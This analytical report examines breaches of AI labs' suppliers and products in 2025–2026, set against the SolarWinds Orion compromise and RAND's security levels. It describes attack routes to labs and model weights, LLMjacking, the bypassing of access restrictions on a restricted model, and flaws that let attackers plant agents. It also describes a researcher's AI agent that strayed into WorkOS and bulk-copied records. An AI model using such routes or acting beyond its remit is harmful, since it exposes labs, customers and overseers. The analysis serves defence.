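In October 2026, security researchers at Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, targeted Anthropic and reported that their AI agents had broken into its internal systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages.

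Anthropic replied that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business software. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral started counting its 12 hours when it made that switch. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had not accessed source code, customers' conversations or model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model).

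Cathedral sells security services and had a reason to make the breach sound serious, while Anthropic had a reason to play it down. But Anthropic's account is more useful for comparison with Orion because it describes an intruder who targeted one particular lab, failed to get in directly, and then got in through a supplier's product.

### Mercor and the labs' training data

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that the company had confirmed a breach and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A supplier like this may know which skills a lab is trying to improve and how.

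The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) explains that TeamPCP used the updates of an automated security scanner to insert its code into LiteLLM. The malicious versions appeared on 24 March on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM's own account, Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*, states that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. G DATA estimated that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded them in that time.

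The harm to Mercor's contractors is better documented than the harm to the labs. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over exposed data that included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the Mercor breach may also have exposed labs' training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that the breach did not affect OpenAI's user data, but the company was still checking whether its datasets were exposed. No lab is known to have confirmed that it lost any datasets.

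Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, by guessing its online location. The group apparently based the guess on Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from the Mercor breach. Using a model this way does not give someone its weights, but the group had bypassed a restriction on one of Anthropic's most sensitive products.

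It is unclear who attacked Mercor. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* notes that the evidence pointed to TeamPCP, although someone using the name of another group, Lapsus$, had claimed responsibility. Tom's Hardware distinguishes TeamPCP from the group that targeted Mercor. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP.

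The SVR apparently planned its route from SolarWinds to its victims. In the Mercor case, by contrast, if several groups were involved in the chain from the scanner to Mythos, each may have used whatever an earlier break-in had made available. A broad theft by criminals could therefore have enabled a narrower attack that the thieves had not planned.

### Breaches that mainly affected the labs' customers

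OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how developers used the website where they manage their access to its models. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that hackers got into Mixpanel with a deceptive text message and that Mixpanel detected them on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date as 9 November.

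The attackers exported data that included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs. It did not include chats, passwords, payment details or API keys, which let a program use an AI model and charge the cost to an account. OpenAI received a copy of the data on 25 November, more than two weeks after Mixpanel noticed the intrusion. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

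In December OpenAI corrected its announcement, which had mentioned only users of its developer service, to say that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. The company said it had notified them with the others. It warned that criminals might use the data to write convincing phishing messages. An intelligence service could use a list of AI developers in the same way, but nothing published indicates that the attackers were after OpenAI's records in particular.

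Most of the breaches in autumn 2026 were more direct attempts to obtain keys. OpenCode makes an AI agent for programmers, and its Console service stores a team's API keys so that members can share them. On 17 October the company announced that someone had broken into an old system the night before. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and may have exposed their keys for all three companies' models.

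The small percentage is weak evidence that the attackers selected their victims. The affected users had linked their accounts to outside AI providers, so the attackers may have taken keys wherever they found them, regardless of who owned them.

OpenCode connected the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack". In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another to copy some of its abilities. If OpenCode was right, the attackers wanted the labs' models and used the customers' accounts to reach them. A rival company, a government or someone hoping to sell a cheap imitation might have that aim. OpenCode did not identify the attackers in its announcement.

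LiteLLM was compromised a second time four days later. In May the project had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that ran its AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October, according to Martin, an unidentified attacker used the key to take control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

LiteLLM wrote that its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version on 21 October. SolarWinds had likewise signed SUNBURST, and the signature gave no protection in either case.

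After release, the attackers behaved quite differently from the Orion operators. Martin reports that the package was on PyPI for about two hours and that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of uploading it, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz considered this typical of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts at the owners' expense.

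By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release. One company's automated systems may download the same package many times, so the number of downloads may overstate the number of victims and is hard to compare with the 18,000 organisations that downloaded tainted Orion updates.

LiteLLM dated the first use of the key to October, five months after the leak. The attacker might have found the key in May and waited, but might equally have found it a few days before using it, so the gap is not good evidence of patience either.

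The theft at Northflank, a cloud hosting company, was again connected with the use of AI accounts. On 30 October the company told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted the passwords and keys they stored on its platform. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that some customers had noticed unauthorised use of their AI keys. Northflank did not say how many customers the breach affected or how the intruders got in. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) describes a wider pattern of hackers collecting AI access tokens for LLMjacking.

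Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, found on 6 October that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the effects on three customers. The intruder read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and chat transcripts from the note-taking company Notion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

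The third customer, Cursor, makes a program for writing code with AI. A key it had given Fireworks provided access to stored records from its coding agents. Some of the records contained credentials, which led to a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool, appearing in Cursor's extension marketplace. As with Mimecast, intruders had used one supplier to reach another, and they could then have reached Cursor's customers through a tool bearing the name of Anthropic's product without breaching Anthropic.

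### WorkOS and a misleading first impression

WorkOS provides software that many companies use to log in their business customers. Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, a Russian report on the WorkOS breach, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the company's clients. WorkOS would be a very valuable target for an intelligence service because control of its login service might give access to accounts at many organisations.

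WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported that an intruder had got into a tool used by its sales team and obtained contact details and summaries of conversations with customers. WorkOS found no evidence of access to its login services. It found signs of an AI-assisted hacking system, and the notice linked to recent reports about attackers using such systems, including one by Wiz about a group that was attacking more IT and software vendors.

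Antipov identified the system as ARTEX. CrowdStrike had recently reported that Vapor Panda, a group it considers Chinese, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. Antipov cautioned that there was no evidence connecting Vapor Panda to WorkOS, although the combination of a supplier to two frontier labs and a tool associated with a Chinese group could suggest a second Orion.

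Four days after the first notice, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributed the activity to a security researcher's AI agent that had reached the company unintentionally. The researcher had come forward with evidence, which an outside forensics firm matched to WorkOS's logs. The researcher said that the data had not gone to anyone else and no longer existed.

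The agent first entered the tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed only after the retrieval had finished, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. A spy who copied a few records a day might have kept access much longer.

No one selected the labs as targets in this case, or even WorkOS. If the researcher had kept quiet, the case might have remained on lists of suspected Chinese operations. The other unattributed incidents could also be mistaken for state espionage, or could be espionage that looks like something else, so a supplier's importance to a lab is not enough to establish why someone attacked it.

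### Suppliers that several labs share

Mercor worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and WorkOS had two of the three as customers. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that the three labs had also relied on one company, Irregular, to test their AI systems. Rival labs may share suppliers because few companies offer such specialised work, or because working for one lab helps a supplier win business from another.

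When several AI labs share a supplier, an attacker who compromises it would have less need to choose among its customers. The Orion operators worked by hand in perhaps one of every 180 exposed organisations. A supplier of training data or model testing may have only a few dozen customers, several of them frontier labs. The attacker would do most of the selecting by choosing that supplier, and might then pursue every lab on its customer list.

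An operation of this kind could look unselective to someone who counted only the share of customers the attackers pursued. It would also infect fewer bystanders who might notice something. But a specialist supplier does not necessarily have the kind of access Orion had. Mercor's records, for example, might reveal what a lab was training its models to do without giving an intruder a way into the lab's network.

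No known incident began with an attacker choosing a supplier because several labs used it. Mercor was the most valuable of the shared suppliers to suffer a confirmed theft, and the attackers got in through a software package that anyone could download.

### How selective the attackers were

The attacks on open-source packages made tainted versions available to everyone who used the packages. The three attacks with known durations lasted from 40 minutes to about three hours. OpenAI said in its statement on TanStack that attackers increasingly target shared software and development tools "rather than any single company".

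Attackers who tamper with popular public packages have little reason to wait. Researchers and security companies can download and examine the packages, so a tainted version is unlikely to last long. The Exchange hackers broke into every server they could find once they expected to lose their access. Attackers who tamper with packages can expect to lose access from the start, so they can get the most from the attack by having the malware collect credentials automatically.

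The attackers apparently wanted credentials or access to AI accounts at TanStack, OpenCode and Northflank, and in the second LiteLLM compromise. The Mixpanel and Mercor attackers took personal and business data, which criminals can use for fraud or extortion. Money is a plausible motive in all these cases, though nobody has established it in most of them.

A longer intrusion also came to light in November 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen users' prompts, the text they send to AI models, from three hosting firms. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many such firms, removed 125 of the three firms' connections from its list of those that promised not to retain data. Prompts can contain business plans or unpublished code, so months of stolen prompts would be useful to spies as well as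 criminals. However, the firms were hosting models for other people, and the theft is not known to have reached a frontier lab's internal systems.

Only the Axios library compromise has a reported connection to a state. The news outlet Axios reported that Google linked the wider hacking campaign to a North Korean group. But North Korean hackers often steal for money, as the 3CX attackers probably did, so their involvement would not show that this was espionage. OpenAI's signing job downloaded the infected version automatically, as any other user's system might have.

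The trojan gave the attackers control of each infected system, so they could still have chosen targets among them afterwards. Investigators of the CCleaner and 3CX compromises at first missed the few computers that received additional malware. Automated jobs like OpenAI's often run on temporary machines that are deleted when the job ends, which would have left the attackers little time to realise they were inside OpenAI. OpenAI's investigation found no sign that they had gone further.

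In two incidents, people specifically targeted Anthropic. One was Cathedral, a security company that reported what it had found. The other was a group of outsiders who sought and gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and no published evidence connects them with a government.

No public case shows a state compromising a vendor in order to reach a frontier AI lab. Each known incident has only some of these elements. A North Korean group compromised a dependency that OpenAI used, researchers entered Anthropic through outside software, and thieves stole from a company that held several labs' training data.

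### Why no state operation is publicly known

Perhaps no such operation has taken place. States may have found easier ways to get what they want from AI labs, as the SVR did when it reached Microsoft's email by guessing a password. They can also recruit employees or send deceptive emails. In October 2026 police arrested a man accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, which would not have required a vendor. Tangermann mentions the arrest but reports no finding that a government was behind it.

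The labs have been willing to report minor incidents, which gives this reading some support. OpenAI announced the Axios incident even though it thought the attackers had probably taken nothing. Outside companies such as Google, Microsoft and Wiz also study attacks on popular packages, so a lab could not easily hide one that had affected thousands of other users.

But these disclosures are a poor test of whether a lab would announce successful espionage. OpenAI had to tell its Mac users to update their applications after the Axios and TanStack incidents, and it notified the people whose details Mixpanel had lost. If a spy copied research plans from a lab's internal network, the lab would have no similar need to contact the public. It might tell only the government, which could want to keep the theft secret while it investigated.

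An operation might also be under way but undiscovered. SUNBURST stayed hidden for about nine months. If attackers started operations like the Orion compromise at an even rate over the two years to December 2026, and each took nine months to discover, about 38% would still be secret at the end of that period. Discovery took almost two years when measured from the attackers' first known access to SolarWinds, and with that delay nearly all of the operations would still be secret.

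The share of small operations that get detected is unknown, for the same reasons as with supplier compromises in general. WorkOS took five days to notice an agent that made no lasting effort to hide, and the prompt thieves operated for months. Neither case involved an intruder known to have the SVR's skill at concealment.

The absence of a public case is stronger evidence against an operation the more likely that operation was to become public. To use invented numbers, someone might start with a 30% estimate that a state had carried out such an operation in these two years. The absence of any report should lower that estimate to about 8% if an operation would have had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, but only to about 24% if it would have had a 25% chance.

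The higher rate may be reasonable for a tainted package that infects thousands of computers and starts stealing at once. For an operation as quiet as the Orion compromise, a rate closer to the lower one seems more realistic, because Orion's discovery depended on one victim with unusual expertise. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that states have not been attacking labs through suppliers noisily and often, but much weaker evidence that none has done so quietly.

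## What the case implies for frontier AI labs

No state is publicly known to have reached a frontier AI lab through a vendor, so the Orion compromise can only support an inference about the labs. It assumes that capable intelligence services will prepare for years to reach valuable targets, that frontier labs are such targets, that labs give outside software and vendors access an intruder could exploit, and that ordinary checks on suppliers would miss a careful compromise. If all four assumptions are true, a lab should plan for an attempt like Orion and should not count on noticing it.

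### How well the premises hold

The attackers spent about 14 months inside SolarWinds before its customers received the first tainted update. A RAND (2024) study on protecting model weights suggests that elaborate state operations are more common than the public record implies. RAND, a US research institute, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

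Outsiders cannot check those recollections. RAND also found that even the most advanced states carry out their most demanding operations infrequently, and since Orion the SVR has usually relied on simpler methods. It is therefore safer to assume only that a service will prepare for years if quicker methods fail or if one supplier gives access to many valuable targets.

The labs' value to a thief is easier to establish. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models from 2023. A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid most of that cost. With enough computing power and knowledge of the model's design, the thief could also run it without the lab's restrictions.

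Labs now hold other secrets that spies would want. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 of undisclosed discoveries by AI companies that posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. An intelligence service that intercepts encrypted messages might learn of such a discovery by stealing only a few documents.

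The public evidence that states have targeted the labs is weaker. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. But some people use false identities to earn a salary rather than to spy. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with bugging the company's headquarters, according to *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (ABC News, 2026). He has not been convicted, and the published accusation does not establish that he worked for a government.

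A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of its technology. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but made no public announcement. The New York Times revealed the breach 15 months later. OpenAI reportedly did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government, but its silence is a reason to doubt that labs announce every theft of research.

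Recent warnings about threats to the labs focus more on China than on Russia, which weakens any prediction that the SVR in particular will attack them. This does less to weaken the broader inference that a state might reach the labs through a trusted vendor, because hackers linked to China and North Korea have also compromised vendors to reach a few victims.

The labs' dependence on outside software is well documented. In 2026 an infected open-source library ran inside the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, and researchers reached Anthropic's pay details through business software. But few suppliers have access as wide as Orion's, so someone who breaks into a sales database may still be far from reaching the model weights.

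The distance between a compromised computer and a lab's model weights depends on how well the lab separates its systems. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected them to confine weights increasingly to data centres. Malware on an employee's computer would be much more dangerous at a lab that still kept weights on such machines.

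The fourth premise is the most likely to weaken with time. FireEye found SUNBURST only by taking apart all of Orion, and few organisations could do that for every update. AI may change that, since it already finds critical bugs in widely used software (The Hacker News, 2026). A frontier lab, with its strong models and large computing budget, could have AI agents take apart each update before anyone installed it.

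AI agents that search code for bugs might still miss a backdoor like SUNBURST. It contained no mistake for them to find, and its developers wrote it to look like SolarWinds' own code. Attackers can also use AI to test whether their code avoids detection.

### Why a lab should not use the average odds

The operators selected about 100 of up to 18,000 exposed organisations, or 0.6%. For a lab that had installed a tainted update, this figure would be the right estimate of its chance of being selected only if it had no reason to think the operators wanted it more, or less, than the others.

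Suppose the operators wanted 200 of the 18,000 organisations. If they had chosen 100 at random, about one of those 100 would have been a target. The number could have been much higher if they were better than chance at recognising their targets.

| Wanted organisations among the 100 selected | Odds for a wanted organisation | Odds for any other organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (about what chance would give) | 0.5% | 0.56% |
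| 20 | 10% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.28% |
| 80 | 40% | 0.11% |

If the operators wanted 80 of the organisations they selected, an organisation they wanted was about 70 times as likely as the average one to be selected. If only one in five of their selections had been organisations they wanted, such an organisation would still have been 18 times as likely.

The number 200 is hypothetical, because nobody outside the SVR knows how many organisations it wanted. A longer list would lower the chance of selection for each. If the SVR had wanted 1,000 organisations and selected 80 of them, that chance would be 8%, still about 14 times the average. Some wanted organisations would also have escaped because the operators did not recognise their network names. A lab whose network bore its name would have had little chance of escaping that way.

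These odds apply only after a supplier has delivered a backdoor. To compare their effect over five years, suppose a lab has 100 suppliers with useful access, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of being used for an operation like Orion. The lab's chance of being selected at least once in that time would be about 0.3% using the average odds of selection, and about 18% using odds of 40%.

All of these inputs are invented except the average. The calculation also assumes that attackers pick suppliers without considering their customers. An attacker targeting a lab would look for its suppliers, which would raise the risk to both the suppliers and the lab. But an intelligence service with no interest in AI might pass over the lab, in which case the 40% would not apply.

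The same reasoning applies when a supplier reports that intruders reached fewer than 1% of its customers. That figure is reassuring to most customers, but a lab that an intelligence service might target should investigate as if it were among those reached until it has evidence that it was not.

### Labs as targets and as suppliers

Intruders may target a frontier lab to steal its weights and research, or to reach its customers. Frontier labs sell coding agents, which write and run programs, and other applications that work inside many organisations. An attacker who tampered with one of these products could reach those organisations much as the attackers who compromised Orion reached SolarWinds' customers.

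Researchers have found flaws that show how much access AI labs' products can have. The Hacker News (2026) described one in ChatGPT Workspace Agents. If an employee clicked a malicious link, an attacker could create an AI agent inside the employee's organisation. The agent would have had the employee's access and could have acted without approval. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

Hacktron, a small security company, found another flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Pedhapati and sudi reported in *Pwning OpenAI Atlas* that they could control a user's tabs, watch browsing as it happened and capture login tokens for any site. An attacker could use those tokens to take over the user's accounts on other sites.

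The two flaws suggest what an attacker could do with a tainted update to the same products, although neither is an example of a compromised vendor, because neither required anyone to break into OpenAI. Agents and browsers need access to files, accounts and websites to be useful, just as Orion needed access to the machines it monitored.

For a service like the SVR, access to a lab's customers may be a better reason to attack the lab than its model weights. In the Orion operation, the SVR took government email, information about sanctions and counterintelligence, and credentials that opened other systems. A lab's products may run at organisations that hold the same kinds of information. The Orion case therefore supports a warning about labs as suppliers more directly than one about stolen weights, since no Orion victim is known to have lost any.

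A lab that considers only its own secrets would underestimate the risk that spies will compromise its products to reach its customers. Its least sensitive application might be the most attractive to a spy if a foreign ministry used it. The lab may not know which customers would interest a particular intelligence service, so it cannot easily decide which products need the most protection.

### Security levels and the labs' commitments

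RAND sorted attackers into five tiers by their resources and skill, and defined five security levels, one for each tier. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including through suppliers, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each tier. It then listed the measures a lab would need at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures concerning suppliers |
|---|---|---|
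| 1 | Amateurs | Check that software is reputable |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Review suppliers' security |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep an inventory of software and hold suppliers to the lab's own standard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Run only approved programs and require strong build security for all software |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

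Orion is hard to place between RAND's fourth and fifth tiers. The fourth covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and the fifth covers only the handful it cares about most. SUNSPOT's engineering and the long preparation suggest the fifth tier, but the operators divided their attention among about a hundred victims, which suggests the fourth. Either way, a lab at level 3 would not have defences designed for such an attacker.

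SolarWinds would probably have passed the supplier checks at the lower levels, because it was a reputable company and a reviewer would have had to find an intrusion that the company itself had missed. The build rules at level 4 would have made tampering harder but not impossible. The level 5 rule still requires someone to judge which outside source is extremely reliable. The higher levels should protect better against an attack like the Orion compromise mainly because they isolate the weights and add independent layers of defence: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

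On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully" at level 3.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal noted that Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. An outside assessor could miss a company's secret defences, but could just as easily miss its weaknesses.

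Anthropic's published position is more useful because the company admits a limit. In an August 2026 risk report, it described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using new chains of zero-day exploits. It added that no frontier developer could withstand these attackers, and that it was investing heavily so that it could.

Anthropic's wording does not exclude everything a state might try. For example, it does not exclude attacks like the two in which the SVR reached Microsoft's email by guessing a password and entered TeamCity servers through a flaw that already had a fix. An Orion-style operation is harder to classify, because a tainted update can arrive through a trusted supplier without any zero-day exploit on the customer's machine. A commitment that described attackers by the access they might already have, as well as by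 their techniques, would make clear whether the lab had planned for this case.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treated protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". The statement does not specify a class of attacker or a rule for suppliers, so outsiders cannot use it to measure OpenAI's security.

RAND pointed out a similar problem in 2024. AI companies had published policies that called for stronger security as models' capabilities became more dangerous, and often defined that security by the attackers it should stop. But the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for the security measures.

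Newer work has concentrated on the highest level. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from frontier labs, including senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The staff's participation does not commit their companies to adopt the standard.

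The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in separate enclaves that run only approved, signed code, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

Thiergart and colleagues also propose stricter rules for suppliers. A lab would keep a list of all its suppliers ranked by importance, assess them continuously and extend its security requirements to their subcontractors. It would look three tiers down its supply chain. Links between sites would use two encryption devices from different makers, so that compromising one maker would not expose the traffic.

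Neither framework deals fully with labs as suppliers. RAND studied only the theft of weights, not tampering with models. Thiergart and colleagues include tampering and would screen outside data for content that could corrupt a model, but their list of critical assets does not name the applications that labs ship to customers. A lab could therefore protect its weights well and still ship a compromised product.

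### Whether a spy would need a vendor

RAND expected the large size of model weights to make theft easier to notice or prevent. A two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy at one megabyte a second. An intruder who sent that much data from a server that normally sends little would stand out.

The large size of model weights protects a lab less against a patient intruder. The Orion operators worked by hand for about seven months before they were discovered. In that time, an intruder could copy two terabytes at about 110 kilobytes a second, which might be hard to see among a lab's other traffic. A hard limit of ten kilobytes a second would extend the theft to more than six years. Size protects the weights from a patient intruder only if the lab also restricts the rate at which data can leave, or notices the theft some other way.

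The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought a lab could use them without much inconvenience, while others considered them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. The limits are difficult partly because a model that serves customers has to send out a lot of data.

Research ideas are too small for their size to protect them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five security levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. RAND considers these much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The Orion operators stole source code and email, so a lab's research would suit their known methods better than its weights would.

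Insiders may offer attackers an easier way in. RAND's experts broadly agreed that they were a significant risk. According to Constantin, OpenAI has responded by hiring from the CIA and dividing its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its employees. These measures would do little against malware that arrives in a supplier's update, so a lab that concentrated on its staff could remain vulnerable to it.

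Distillation, or training another model on the original's answers, is cheaper still and needs no intrusion if the lab sells access. But it copies the model only partially, and an outsider cannot distil a model that the lab keeps for its own use. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to get more of their value from using models internally to automate research, which would make distillation a poorer substitute for theft.

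#### The intrusion into OpenAI

An intrusion made public in September 2026 is a useful test of how hard it is to attack a lab directly. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identifies the intruders as three researchers from India-based Hacktron. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) adds that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws.

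The researchers used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to exploit a flaw in a forum. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, explains that they combined this flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets people use one login for several services. They took over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then reached an internal code repository. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) reports that Hacktron dated the intrusion to 25 July.

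Three people using a commercially available model reached OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours, while the Orion attackers needed more than a year to get a backdoor to SolarWinds' customers. On this evidence, an intelligence service that wanted a quick look at OpenAI's code in July 2026 would have been unwise to start with a vendor.

The direct route looks less favourable if the attacker wants to keep its access. The researchers could stop once they had proved their point, whereas a spy would have had to stay hidden while searching for something valuable. The researchers also reached a code repository but are not known to have reached any model weights. OpenAI learned of the flaws from the researchers and now works with Hacktron to find more. A spy would not have reported the flaws, but could still have lost access as soon as somebody else did.

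Successful intrusions also attract more attention than failed ones. Many people look for flaws in OpenAI's systems, and 72 hours is how long one successful team took. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's direct attack failed, and it got in only through a supplier's product. If OpenAI got its forum software from a supplier, even the Hacktron intrusion would be partly a case of vendor risk.

Labs will presumably close routes for direct attack as researchers find them. If failed direct attacks drove the SVR to target suppliers, as Alperovitch believed, better security at the labs could also make their vendors more attractive targets. A lab should therefore not put off securing its suppliers just because one direct attack is easy.

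An attacker can use more than one route. At the think tank that Volexity investigated, the intruders had already got in two other ways before they used Orion. Compromising a vendor can also be worth more effort than compromising a single lab, because it may give access to several labs and to government customers.

### Which defences follow, and what they cost

The easiest useful step is to limit supplier software to the internet connections and internal systems it needs. Administrators would need time to set this up, and a few features might stop working. Requiring new open-source packages to reach a minimum age before they are installed is also easy, although it would delay some security fixes.

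Protecting weights properly is harder because it changes how people work. At level 3, RAND would let authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software would ease the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run experiments without being able to copy the model.

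Under the stricter level 5 draft, researchers could not run a new program in a weight enclave until somebody had tested and signed it. Staff would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Protecting research ideas at the highest levels could also mean limiting remote work and travel, which would make it harder to recruit and keep staff.

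An isolated network still needs hardware and software from outside. Malware that arrived in an update could not easily receive instructions, but it might damage files or corrupt experiments without them. Somebody could also alter a chip during manufacturing and bypass the other defences. Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs test samples of AI chips before accepting them and agree security features with chipmakers before the design is final. This takes years and depends on whether suppliers cooperate.

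Labs also need to protect their customers, which isolating the weights does not do. They could compare separate builds of each application, as SolarWinds began to do after the compromise, and keep signing keys off ordinary development systems. Customers could limit what coding agents may open or change without approval. Each limit would make the agents somewhat slower or less useful, which matters because people buy them to save time.

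A lab that accepted all these burdens on its own might fall behind its competitors. According to Mehta, Rosen warned that stronger isolation and tighter controls could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response to Orion, said the labs should "be required to do a lot more". Regulation could place similar burdens on competitors, although it would not bind foreign labs. RAND also thought that level 5 would probably require help from the national security community. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, people who worked on the RAND report have proposed a national effort to reach that level.

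The SL5 Task Force proposes a compromise in which labs would prepare now for the slow parts, such as buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to. This would spare them some of the daily inconvenience until they thought it necessary, but they would have to decide in time. The Orion attackers were inside SolarWinds for almost two years before anyone found the backdoor, and isolating a network cannot recover weights or research that an intruder has already copied.
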